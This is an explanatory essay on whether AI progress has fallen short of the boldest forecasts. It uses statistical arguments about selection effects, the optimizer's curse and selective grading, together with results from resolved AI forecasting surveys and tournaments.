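# Has AI progress been slower than the strongest optimists predicted?

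## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Researchers, company heads and outside observers have published forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) since the field began in the 1950s. A typical forecast gives a date by which machines will do something they cannot yet do, such as write software without supervision. Forecasts for the same milestone often differ by decades. People who follow these forecasts often say that milestones are reached later than the boldest forecasters expected, and some conclude that today's boldest forecasts deserve less weight.

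"Optimist" here means someone who expects fast progress, whether or not they welcome it, and some of the best-known optimists fear that fast progress will end in catastrophe. The strongest optimists are the forecasters who expected the fastest AI progress at a given date. The date matters because people move in and out of the group. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is a prominent member now, but in 2018 he gave even odds of human-level AI only by about 2070. That date had moved to about 2050 by early 2020 and to 2027 by December 2022, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from the AI Futures Project, which he founded.

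### Three versions of the claim

The weak version of the claim is that someone has always been too optimistic about AI progress. This is hard to deny but implies very little. Among a hundred forecasters, whoever predicts the earliest date will usually be too early, even if the group as a whole is not biased towards early or late dates. This is a selection effect, a pattern that results from how the cases were chosen.

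The middle version of the claim is that the same people or the same method repeatedly predict faster progress than occurs. For example, one reason for doubt in *On January 1 2030 there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that some well-known people who make aggressive predictions now also made aggressive predictions in the past that were wrong. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) This version is persuasive because the errors repeat. An unbiased forecaster would have only a 1 in 32 chance of predicting too fast five times in a row if the forecasts were independent. They seldom are, since one shortage of computer chips can delay five milestones at once. The "well-known people" can also be chosen afterwards from those who were wrong, which brings the argument closer to the weak version.

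The strong version of the claim is that each layer of AI system building was harder than its enthusiasts expected, so today's boldest forecasts should be discounted. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, came close to this position in an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why he spoke of a decade of agents when others spoke of a year, and Karpathy answered that "there's some over-prediction going on in the industry". He said researchers had tried to build complete agents too early several times. They trained systems to play video games, and he worked on one that operated web pages by keyboard and mouse, before anyone had the language models that such agents now depend on. He thought some parts might still be missing. "It just feels like a decade to me", he said, basing the estimate on about 15 years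 of seeing how other people's predictions turned out.

The strong version of the claim combines a historical claim with an inference, and the inference could fail even if the historical claim is true. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, observes that AI companies scale up one method until the returns shrink and then find another to scale up. If that continues, each method can fall short of its enthusiasts' hopes while overall progress stays on a steady trend. The inference also relies on the outside view, which means forecasting from the outcomes of similar past cases, and people disagree about which cases are similar.

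### The four layers

A layer is one stage in building an AI system. Someone cooking dinner for eight can serve as the example for all four.

Pre-training means training a model to predict what comes next in very large amounts of text or other data. The training software compares each prediction with the real continuation and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, repeating this trillions of times. Given the first lines of a lasagne recipe, a pre-trained model will produce a plausible remainder, because its training data included thousands of recipes. It may also produce a reader's complaint about the recipe, because such complaints also follow recipes on the internet.

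Reinforcement learning is further training that rewards a model for outputs that score well. The score can come from people who compare two answers and choose the more helpful one, or from an automatic check, as when a maths problem has a known solution. Training on people's choices leads the model to answer a cook's question instead of producing readers' complaints. Training on automatic checks makes the model more reliable at working in steps, such as converting a recipe for six into one for eight by multiplying every quantity by four thirds.

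Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses to work on a question after it has been trained. For example, a model asked to schedule three dishes that need the same oven at different temperatures may well produce a timetable with a clash if it has to answer at once. If it has ten minutes, it can draft a timetable, find the clash and start again. A company pays for this extra computation on every question, in addition to the one-time cost of training.

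Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. With it, the model can open the supermarket's website, place the order, find that the cream is out of stock, change the menu and note what is left to do. An agent is a model that uses scaffolding to carry out a task over many steps.

Since each layer depends on the ones beneath it, it can be hard to tell which one caused a success or a failure. An agent that orders the wrong cream may have poor tools, or good tools but a weak model. Wiblin describes the same difficulty with the first "reasoning models", which OpenAI introduced in late 2024. These had more reinforcement learning and much more time to think, and outsiders could not at first tell how much each change contributed to the improvement. Showing that every layer was harder than expected therefore requires separate evidence about each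 one, which a disappointing product does not provide.

### What a forecast consists of

A complete forecast has an event, a date and a probability. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch, 2025) gives all three for the arrival of a "superhuman coder" inside the leading AI company. Using 5% of its computing budget, the company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and the agents must on average do the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Eli Lifland gave even odds of this by 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to some time after 2050. Nikola Jurkovic's central date was 2028, with an interval from 2026 to 2040. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch jointly estimated 2033, with an interval from 2027 to beyond 2050.

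Nobody can carry a spread like that into a headline, so writers reduce it to one year, and there is more than one way to do so. The modal year is the single most likely year. The median year is the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance. Here is an invented forecast in which they differ:

| Year of arrival | Chance of arrival in that period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
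| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 15% | 43% |
| 2029 | 12% | 55% |
| 2030 | 9% | 64% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 18% | 82% |
| Later or never | 18% | 100% |

The modal year is 2027, because no other year is more likely. The median year is 2029, because the cumulative probability passes 50% during that year. The median is later than the mode because the distribution has a long right tail. Progress can bring the date forward by only the few years that remain, while a war, a ban or a missing idea can delay it by decades.

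This forecaster gives a 72% chance that the event will not have happened by the end of 2027. If 2027 passes without it, that is the outcome they thought more likely, and it favours a more sceptical forecast only slightly. Compared with a sceptic who gave that outcome a 98% chance, the evidence favours the sceptic by a factor of about 1.4 (98/72).

The forecaster's dates will also move even if the forecaster hasn't changed their mind. If the event doesn't happen in 2026 or 2027, and the forecaster scales the remaining 72 points of probability up to 100 in the same proportions, the modal year becomes 2028 and the 50% point falls at the end of 2030. A reader could easily mistake this for an admission that progress has been slow, when the dates moved only because the event has not happened yet.

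*Updating my AI timelines* gives a median year of 2047 for transformative AI but a modal year of around 2035. The author attributes the late median to possible coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance of being fundamentally wrong. If none of those came about, the author would weakly bet on a date before 2039.

Confusion between modal and median forecasts has already affected the public argument. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which AI overtakes people during 2027. They later added a note to the foreword saying that 2027 was their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. When their group, the AI Futures Project, released a new forecasting model, several newspapers reported a delay. The group objected that the articles had compared the old modal year with the new model's output when every input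 was set to its median value. That output is a third kind of figure, and it can differ noticeably from the median of the model's simulations.

A "fast but plausible" scenario is a single story told at a speed that its writers consider possible but do not necessarily expect. Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the final text of *AI 2027*, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five futures would go more slowly. In the invented table, that point also falls in 2027, two years before the median. *AI 2027* became a fast scenario partly by accident. Lifland explained in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. The median then moved later, and Alexander says one reason they kept the story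 as it was is that it "would be annoying to change".

A scenario can describe faster progress than its writers think likely, even when every step looks reasonable. Suppose a story needs four consecutive steps, and each independently has a 70% chance of taking one year and a 30% chance of taking three. A writer who picks the likelier length each time will finish in four years. But the chance that all four steps take one year is only 24% (0.7 to the fourth power), and the most likely total is six years, at 41%. Lifland raises a related problem in the AXRP interview. If some drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always chooses the likeliest next month will never include one, although the chance of at least one over two years is about 52%. So a detailed scenario can be its writers' best guess at each point and still describe a future they think improbable.

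### Four things that "slower" can refer to

Benchmark scores are results on fixed sets of test problems. They are the easiest measure to check, and companies publish them with nearly every new model.

Usefulness at work is how much more people get done with AI, and it can lag far behind the scores. If coding fills half of an engineer's week and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the whole week's work goes only about 1.8 times as fast, because meetings and decisions about what to build take as long as before. Wiblin repeats a remark Patel made at the end of 2025, that models were becoming impressive as fast as people who expected AGI soon had predicted, but useful at the rate predicted by people who expected it late.

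Revenue is what customers pay for AI systems, and adoption is how many people use them. Price, regulation and habit affect both, so a capable system can go unused in a hospital for years while a weaker one sells well to students.

Most of the famous dates refer to the arrival of human-level AI, which is the hardest of the four to define. When the AXRP interviewer asked why the story had superhuman AI in 2027, Lifland first asked which milestone the interviewer meant, because the answer depends on it. In *Updating my AI timelines*, the event is a year in which world output grows by more than 30%, or something equally significant. Its author thinks AI could be highly competent, general and dangerous well before then. Two people who expect much the same future can therefore give dates ten years apart because they are dating different milestones.

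For quantities that change gradually, progress can be compared exactly with a forecast by using a pace ratio, which is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the forecast implied. If a forecast implied that a quantity would double every six months and it doubled every eight, the pace ratio is 6/8, or 0.75. Anything below 1 means progress was slower than forecast. The arrival of human-level AI has no pace ratio before it happens. A forecast of it for 2030 is unexpired, meaning that its date has not yet come, so it cannot yet have failed.

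### The conditions of a fair test

A fair test needs forecasters named in advance, dated statements, a rule for deciding whether each prediction came true, and a count of hits as well as misses. Arguments about forecasting seldom meet these conditions. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on how well people predict events ten or more years away. Most of the arguments he had seen were anecdotes, in which supporters of long-range forecasting listed a few old predictions that look prescient and skeptics listed a few that failed badly.

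Naming the forecasters in advance prevents anyone from later dropping the ones who did well. Dated statements also matter, because people's memories of what they expected drift towards what happened. Even a careful record can be uncertain in places. AI Futures Project gives 2070 as the date for Kokotajlo's view in 2018, but it reconstructed that date from a 30% chance he gave for 2040 on the forecasting site Metaculus, and marks it with a "maybe".

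A resolution rule states in advance what will count as the predicted event. Muehlhauser cites a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide would be 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check. He also cites a 1964 forecast that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but it is unclear whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and could do nothing else would qualify. Even a precise rule is not enough if outsiders can't check the result. The definition of a superhuman coder is about as exact as such definitions get, but it depends on a company's computing budget and the speed of its best engineer, and only the company would have those figures.

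The count of hits and misses must account for the probabilities forecasters stated. As Muehlhauser points out, a forecaster who is right half the time has done well if they claimed 50% confidence and badly if they claimed 90%. The count must also include forecasts that were too slow. If a milestone came in 2026, someone who expected it in 2024 was too optimistic by two years, but someone who expected it in 2040 was too pessimistic by 14. The boldest forecasts must also be compared with a baseline, such as a simple extension of the existing trend or more cautious forecasts from the same date.

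## Why the most extreme forecasts miss even when no one is biased

A miss by one of the strongest optimists is evidence of bias only if chance would rarely produce one as large. Chance alone produces surprisingly large misses, and their size depends on how many people made a forecast.

### The earliest of many forecasts

Suppose that an event is 10 years away and a group of people forecast when it will happen. Their errors are independent, and each is as likely to be early as late. Because the wait cannot be negative, it is natural to treat the errors as proportional, so that answers of 5 and 20 years are both wrong by a factor of two. Statisticians describe such errors with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the forecast follows the ordinary bell curve. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, about two thirds of the forecasts fall between 6 and 16.5 years. The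 median forecast is 10 years, which is correct.

The typical earliest forecast depends on how far, on average, the most extreme of n draws from a bell curve falls from the middle. That distance is 1.16 standard deviations for 5 draws, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for it, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, that works for any n from 2 to 100 million. Multiplying the distance by 0.5 and converting back from logarithms gives the typical earliest forecast. Among 20 people, it is 10 × e^(−0.5 × 1.87), or 3.9 years.

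| Number of forecasters | Typical earliest forecast | Pace ratio for that forecast | Typical latest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.6 years | 0.56 | 18 years |
| 20 | 3.9 years | 0.39 | 25 years |
| 100 | 2.9 years | 0.29 | 35 years |
| 1,000 | 2.0 years | 0.20 | 51 years |

Forecasters in the larger groups are no worse than those in the smaller ones, and the median is right in every group. But someone who looked only at the boldest forecast would conclude that progress ran at 56% of the expected speed with five forecasters and 29% with a hundred. Far more people publish forecasts about AI now than twenty years ago, so the boldest forecast should miss by more even if forecasters have not gotten worse.

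The boldest forecaster can also be a different person for each milestone. If 20 independent forecasters are each too early half the time, the chance that none of them is too early on a given milestone is about one in a million. The boldest forecasts for ten milestones would therefore almost certainly all be too early. That record would support the weak version of the claim but not the middle version, which requires the same people or the same method to fail repeatedly.

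### When forecasters share an error

AI forecasters read the same papers, extend the same trend lines and talk to one another, so their errors are not independent. Suppose each person's error is as large as before, but half of its variance comes from a mistake they all share. The forecasts are then closer together, so the earliest of 100 is typically 59% below the median instead of 71%. But the median is no longer dependable, and in about a third of cases it will be under 7 years or over 14. Asking more people won't help, because each new forecaster makes the same mistake.

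A shared error on one milestone may just be bad luck, such as a war nobody foresaw, but errors in the same direction on many milestones are a bias. Suppose everyone's forecast is 30% too short, so that the median forecast for an event 10 years away is 7 years. The earliest of five such forecasters will typically predict 3.9 years, but so will the earliest of 20 unbiased forecasters. Detecting a bias therefore requires looking at the median forecast instead of the earliest, over enough milestones for luck to even out.

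A real bias could come from people's choice of career. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by the research project AI Impacts, argues that people who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to become AI researchers, and that those who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to specialise in AGI. In the MIRI dataset, a collection of predictions, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside that specialty. AI Impacts treats the two decades as a rough upper limit on the bias, since some of the gap may come from the specialists knowing more about the subject.

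The published record can also skew toward early dates even if forecasters are unbiased. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the other five will have no reason to. Anyone who collects predictions from these books will find five early dates and no late ones. Compilers have also left out late predictions by mistake. One group of people had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never, and an early version of the MIRI dataset recorded the first answer as a prediction of 70 years and omitted the others. Surveys suffer less from such effects because people answer whatever their view is. At a very rough estimate, median predictions from public statements were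 less than a decade earlier than those from surveys.

Both figures appear in AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), so they describe a much smaller field than today's. They are also large enough to matter, since a bias of even one decade would be far more important for a forecast of 2030 than for one of 2080.

### The optimizer's curse

Selection affects choices among methods as well as choices among forecasters. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses decisions in which someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. If three projects are all truly worth zero, and the errors in their estimates average zero with a standard deviation of 1, each estimate is unbiased. But the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed by that much. With 30 projects, the expected disappointment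 is about 2.

The curse weakens when the options differ in true value, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figures after a reader found an error in their simulation. If the true values of the three projects are one standard deviation apart, decision-makers pick the best one 73% of the time and their expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally reported. At three standard deviations apart, they pick the best one 98% of the time and the expected disappointment falls to 0.07.

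The strong version of the claim is that each layer proved harder than its enthusiasts expected. That could happen even in a field with no general tendency towards optimism. AI companies choose among many possible methods and invest most in the ones that look most promising. Even if researchers' estimates are right on average across all methods, their estimates for the chosen ones will tend to be too high. Methods that researchers underestimated will be missing from the history, because few people pursued them. The enthusiasts for each method are also the people with the highest estimates for it, so looking at their expectations selects for overestimates a second time.

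New methods should disappoint most, because people know least about them. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labeled 50, which is almost exactly right. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels can be wrong by up to 19 coins in either direction, and the highest reads 60. Someone who chooses that box because of its label expects 60 coins and gets 45, fewer than the first box holds.

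Smith and Winkler's remedy, hierarchical Bayesian analysis, combines each estimate with a prior, meaning what one would have expected before making the estimate, and gives less weight to less certain estimates. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, its author and a colleague used the same technique in a similar paper a year after Smith and Winkler's.

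Suppose that milestones comparable to the event 10 years away usually take about 10 years, and that their times vary as much as the forecasters' errors do. Each forecaster should then move their estimate halfway towards 10 years on the logarithmic scale. If all 20 do so, the earliest forecast is typically 6.3 years instead of 3.9.

That is still almost four years too early, even though every forecaster has now correctly adjusted their own estimate. The boldest forecaster doesn't know that the other 19 expected a longer wait. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction for an oil field has usually overestimated the oil the most. A reader who can see all 20 forecasts can correct for it by giving weight to the whole group. The correction also depends on the prior, so someone who thinks comparable milestones take 30 years will move a bold forecast much further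 than someone who thinks they take five.

### Grading forecasters after a surprise

People often check forecasts only after something dramatic has happened. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, for example, journalists gave much attention to the economists who had predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) showed that this habit can make a badly exaggerated forecast look better than the best possible one.

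One simulation generated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger random part. The best possible forecast was the predictable part alone. An "extremist" forecast always added 2.5 to the best forecast, on a scale where 95% of outcomes were below 1.64. A third forecast was always zero.

| Forecast | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
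| Predictable part | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always zero | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Predictable part plus 2.5 ("extremist") | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist forecast is by far the least accurate overall, but it is the most accurate for the highest outcomes. Those outcomes were high mainly because their random component was high, which nobody could have foreseen, and the forecast's constant exaggeration happened to make up for it.

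After a sudden advance in AI, people may look for those who predicted it. Forecasters who always expect fast progress then look the most accurate, but they look the least accurate if people check after a disappointing year. Neither check measures skill, because people chose when to check based on what had just happened.

Selective grading also rewards dishonesty. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that a forecaster who expects to be graded only after extreme events has an incentive to exaggerate their probability, because nobody checks the forecast if the event doesn't happen. Lerch and colleagues write that "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". The economist Steven Levitt gave an example on the Freakonomics podcast. His mother predicted a stock market crash every year and was right twice in 15 years. She talked about those two, and he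 had to remind her of the other 13.

As a remedy, Lerch and colleagues recommend sorting cases by forecast instead of by outcome. For example, a grader could collect every event to which a forecaster gave a 20% chance and check whether about a fifth of them happened. This is safe when all the forecasts come from one person. Picking the boldest of many people's forecasts also sorts cases by forecast, but it brings back the winner's curse because it ignores the information in the other people's forecasts.

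The dilemma arises only when outcomes are hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made the predictable part of the outcome large enough, the best forecast scored better than the others even on the extreme outcomes. Grading forecasts after the event should therefore do less harm for quantities that follow a steady trend, such as the computing power used in training, than for breakthroughs.

### People who correctly called an extreme outcome

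Denrell and Fang (2010) argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that a correct bold prediction can be a sign of poor judgement. They based this on a formal model, two laboratory experiments and seven *Wall Street Journal* surveys from July 2002 to July 2005. In these surveys, about 50 economists forecast inflation, interest rates and similar figures every six months. As Keohane (2011) explains in *That guy who called the big one?*, Denrell and Fang counted an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the economists' average prediction. They then compared each economist's record of predicting extreme outcomes with that economist's overall accuracy.

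The economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes were less accurate overall, with a correlation of 0.53 between success at extreme predictions and average error, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. One analyst correctly predicted six extreme outcomes, more than anyone else, and had the worst overall record. In the interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) put this analyst's average error at 41.5%, against 17.4% for the others. He also described Sung Won Sohn, who ranked first in the last period after predicting high inflation when most economists expected it to be low. Sohn had visited a California jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, and concluded that there had to be money around. In the two preceding periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th of 55.

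NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who overreact to signals make more extreme forecasts, so they also make more of the extreme forecasts that come true. For example, a careful economist might make two extreme forecasts in 20 and get one right, while a reckless one makes 15 and gets three right. The reckless economist has three times as many successes to talk about, but also has 12 failures, compared with one for the careful economist.

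A hostile reviewer on the investors' site Daily Speculations objects that three years is a short period, that the measure is unusual and that the correlation is partly built into it. The last objection has some merit, because someone who makes many extreme forecasts will usually have both more hits and larger errors, whatever the reason for the boldness. But Denrell and Fang describe this same process, so their warning still holds, although the 0.53 correlation is weaker as separate evidence for it. The short period is a more serious problem, because one unusual economic cycle could have shaped the whole result.

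The finding is a reason not to trust an AI forecaster on the strength of one spectacular success, whether that person is an optimist who foresaw how capable language models would become or a sceptic who foresaw a particular disappointment. It isn't evidence for later dates. Denrell adds that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke, but this depends on the setting. In the *Journal*'s surveys, the economists closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate. But if the conventional forecast underestimates the pace of progress, as it could in a fast-moving field, people who depart from it can be right repeatedly for good reasons.

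### Short forecasts expire first

Suppose 100 unbiased forecasters, with the same spread of errors, predict the date of an event that is 10 years away. After five years, about 8 of their dates have passed. After eight years about 33 have, and just before the event about 50 have. All of these forecasts were too early. The other 50 were too late, but that becomes clear only when the event happens. Until then, the group's record contains only over-optimistic errors, even though the group is unbiased.

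If a milestone has not happened yet, every expired forecast of it was too early. A list of such forecasts will therefore look one-sided, however good the forecasters were. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, can be used to work out what the list implies.

Suppose that people once forecast human-level AI for 2000, 2010 and 2020, and that someone in 2026 considers 2028 and 2050 equally likely. All three forecasts were certain to fail whether human-level AI comes in 2028 or 2050. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two possibilities by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under each. Here the ratio is 1, so the odds remain even and the failures are no reason to prefer 2050 to 2028. They do rule out dates up to 2020, so anyone who had put probability on those dates must move it to later ones.

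If forecasters have any skill, a large number of failed early forecasts slightly favours an earlier arrival date for AI. Among people forecasting in 1990 with the same proportional errors as before, about 32% would name a year before 2020 if the true date is 2028, but only about 8% would if it is 2050. This argument depends on forecasters having skill, and AI Impacts found that, apart from very old ones, older and newer predictions had fairly similar distributions. It took this as weak evidence that new information had little effect on the predictions.

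Failed forecasts can still lower trust in the method that produced them. Suppose a method produced the dates 2000, 2010 and 2020, and now produces 2028. A reader thinks the method is equally likely to be good or worthless. If it is good, each of its dates has a 50% chance of being right. If it is worthless, each date has a 10% chance, the same chance the reader would have given it without the method. Before counting the failures, the reader gives the 2028 forecast a 30% chance, the average of the two.

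A good method had a 12.5% chance of failing three times in a row (0.5 cubed), and a worthless one had a 73% chance (0.9 cubed). The reader's confidence that the method is good should therefore fall from 50% to about 15%, and the chance of the 2028 forecast being right should fall from 30% to about 16%. More failures can't push that chance below 10%, because 10% is what the reader would believe without the method. The failures reduce the support the method gave to 2028, but they aren't themselves evidence for 2050.

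How much the first three failures should lower confidence in the newest date depends on whether the same method produced all four. If the earlier dates came from methods that had little in common with the one behind the newest, their failures are a much weaker reason to doubt the newest date.

### A test in two stages

A fair test has to choose the strongest optimists using one set of questions and grade them on another. The grader takes people who answered both sets, picks those who expected the fastest progress on the first, whether or not they turned out to be right, and scores only their answers to the second. Luck that made them look bold on the first set will not carry over to the second.

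The following table shows a hypothetical case in which every event is really 10 years away and the grader picks the 20 boldest of 100 forecasters. The figures are typical forecasts in years.

| Why the 20 gave early dates | The 20, first set | The 20, second set | The other 80, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 5.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Half chance, half lasting personal optimism | 5.0 | 7.0 | 10.9 |
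| Lasting personal optimism | 5.0 | 5.0 | 11.9 |
| Chance, plus a 30% bias that everyone has | 3.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

If the optimists were too early only by chance, they will do as well as everyone else on the second set. If they are still too early and the others are not, their optimism is a lasting trait, which is the middle version of the claim. If both groups are too early by the same amount, the whole field is biased and there is no reason to single out the most optimistic forecasters.

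Some evidence from other subjects suggests that such traits can last. Engelberg and Manski, in a paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, found that professional economic forecasters who gave favourable figures in one survey tended to do so in later ones. Scott Alexander reported on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, that among the "superforecasters" studied by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the correlation in accuracy from one year to the next was 0.65, and about 70% kept their status. But UCLA Anderson Review describes two tournaments for social scientists in which the teams that did best in the first did not usually do so in the second. Around 80% of the participants had never forecast before. These mixed results are a good reason to run the test on AI forecasters instead of assuming that past optimists will keep making the same error.

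The second set needs questions with an answer on a fixed date, such as the best score on a particular benchmark at the end of a year, so that a slow forecast can be proved wrong on the same day as a fast one. The set should also include every question the forecasters answered, whatever the outcome, to avoid the forecaster's dilemma.

If the optimists were biased, their median forecasts would be too fast on clearly more than half of the second set. On 20 independent questions, an unbiased group would be too fast on 15 or more only about 2% of the time. AI questions are rarely independent, so a test would need more than 20 of them to be equally convincing.

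## Surveys and tournaments whose questions have resolved

Since 2016, researchers have run several studies in which many people forecast the same AI milestones and someone later compared the answers with what happened. These studies avoid most of the selection effects above, because the organisers recorded everyone's answers before anyone knew the outcomes. On most resolved questions asked since 2021, the typical participant expected slower progress than occurred.

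That is only weak evidence about the strongest optimists. Suppose a group's median forecast for a test score is 60%, its most optimistic tenth expect at least 85%, and the actual score is 75%. Progress was faster than the median forecast but slower than the optimists expected. Only a score above 85% would mean that the optimists also underestimated progress.

Studies often publish how likely the typical participant thought fast progress was, rather than what the most optimistic participants predicted. Participants usually give a range as well as a best guess, so an organiser can report, for example, that the typical participant gave the outcome only a 5% chance. This shows how much the outcome surprised the typical participant, but another participant may have expected it.

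### Two benchmarks from 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would achieve on four benchmarks by each June from 2022 to 2025. The two best known are MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. The platform Hypermind collected and combined forecasts from between 60 and 70 people.

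| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were above the top of the group's 90% range. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, which made the surprise look larger than it was. But Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027* and is now among the best-known optimists, greatly underestimated progress in 2022 in his own published MATH forecast. He thought the result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the software's limit.

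On 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts resolved, Google released its Minerva model, which raised the best score on MATH from about 7% to 50%. If Google had released it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have overestimated progress.

Steinhardt graded the second year of forecasts in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). By then he had registered his own forecasts, which took the first year's surprise into account. The MATH score for June 2023 was 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and the MMLU score was somewhat above his median. The crowd on Metaculus did about as well, but Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU. A method that scored about 10 points higher on MATH did not count, because its developers had trained it on data the rules excluded.

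The original group expected 52% on MATH by June 2025. The best score at the start of 2025 was 94.8%, and a Metaculus question by Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, resolved at that figure.

A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, mentioned in Open Philanthropy (2023), found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had erred in the opposite direction, expecting faster progress than occurred.

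### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast threats to humanity. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitics. Over four months, participants argued in teams and revised their forecasts. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, including four about what AI could do.

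| Outcome | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance domain experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score achieved | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score achieved | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score achieved (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached gold level at the Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school students, in July 2025. Neither group had given more than a 10% chance of that happening so early. On the three benchmarks, the experts underestimated progress, but not by a wide margin. The superforecasters gave less than a 10% chance to two of the three results. An optimistic expert could easily have been right about all three, so these results are much stronger evidence against the typical participant's forecasts than against those of the strongest optimists.

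The superforecasters' first answers were worse. According to Steinhardt, they initially put the 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, only about five points above Minerva's score around the time they answered. They raised their forecasts a great deal in the later stage.

The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so a general pessimism about technology would not explain these errors. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

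Across all resolved questions in the tournament, individual participants' forecasts were no more accurate than forecasts made by assuming no change or by extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says this is partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Participants' accuracy was unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk, so the tournament gives little help in deciding whose views about the more distant future to trust.

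### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at the leading machine learning conferences, with 352 taking part in 2016 and about 740 in 2022. Both surveys included the same 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay or folding laundry as well as the best humans. Alexander (2023) graded both sets of answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article for the magazine *Asterisk*.

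The 2016 researchers did well. By Alexander's count, their median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six. Only one outcome fell outside their 90% range. They were 90% sure that AI would have beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, and it had not. They were also too optimistic about laundry and telephone banking, but their median date for the history essay was 2023, the year in which Alexander judged that AI reached that milestone.

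The 2022 researchers did far worse. Nine of the milestones had happened by the time Alexander wrote, all earlier than the median forecast. The researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so early. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released three months after the survey closed, achieved five that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. Others had happened before the survey began. An AI called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median forecast for that milestone was 2027.

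A few respondents answered that some milestones had already happened, so the earliest forecasts were right where the median was wrong by years. The median's errors also show that many researchers did not know what AI could already do. Their median is therefore a poor standard for judging whether progress was fast, since someone who kept up with the news would have beaten it.

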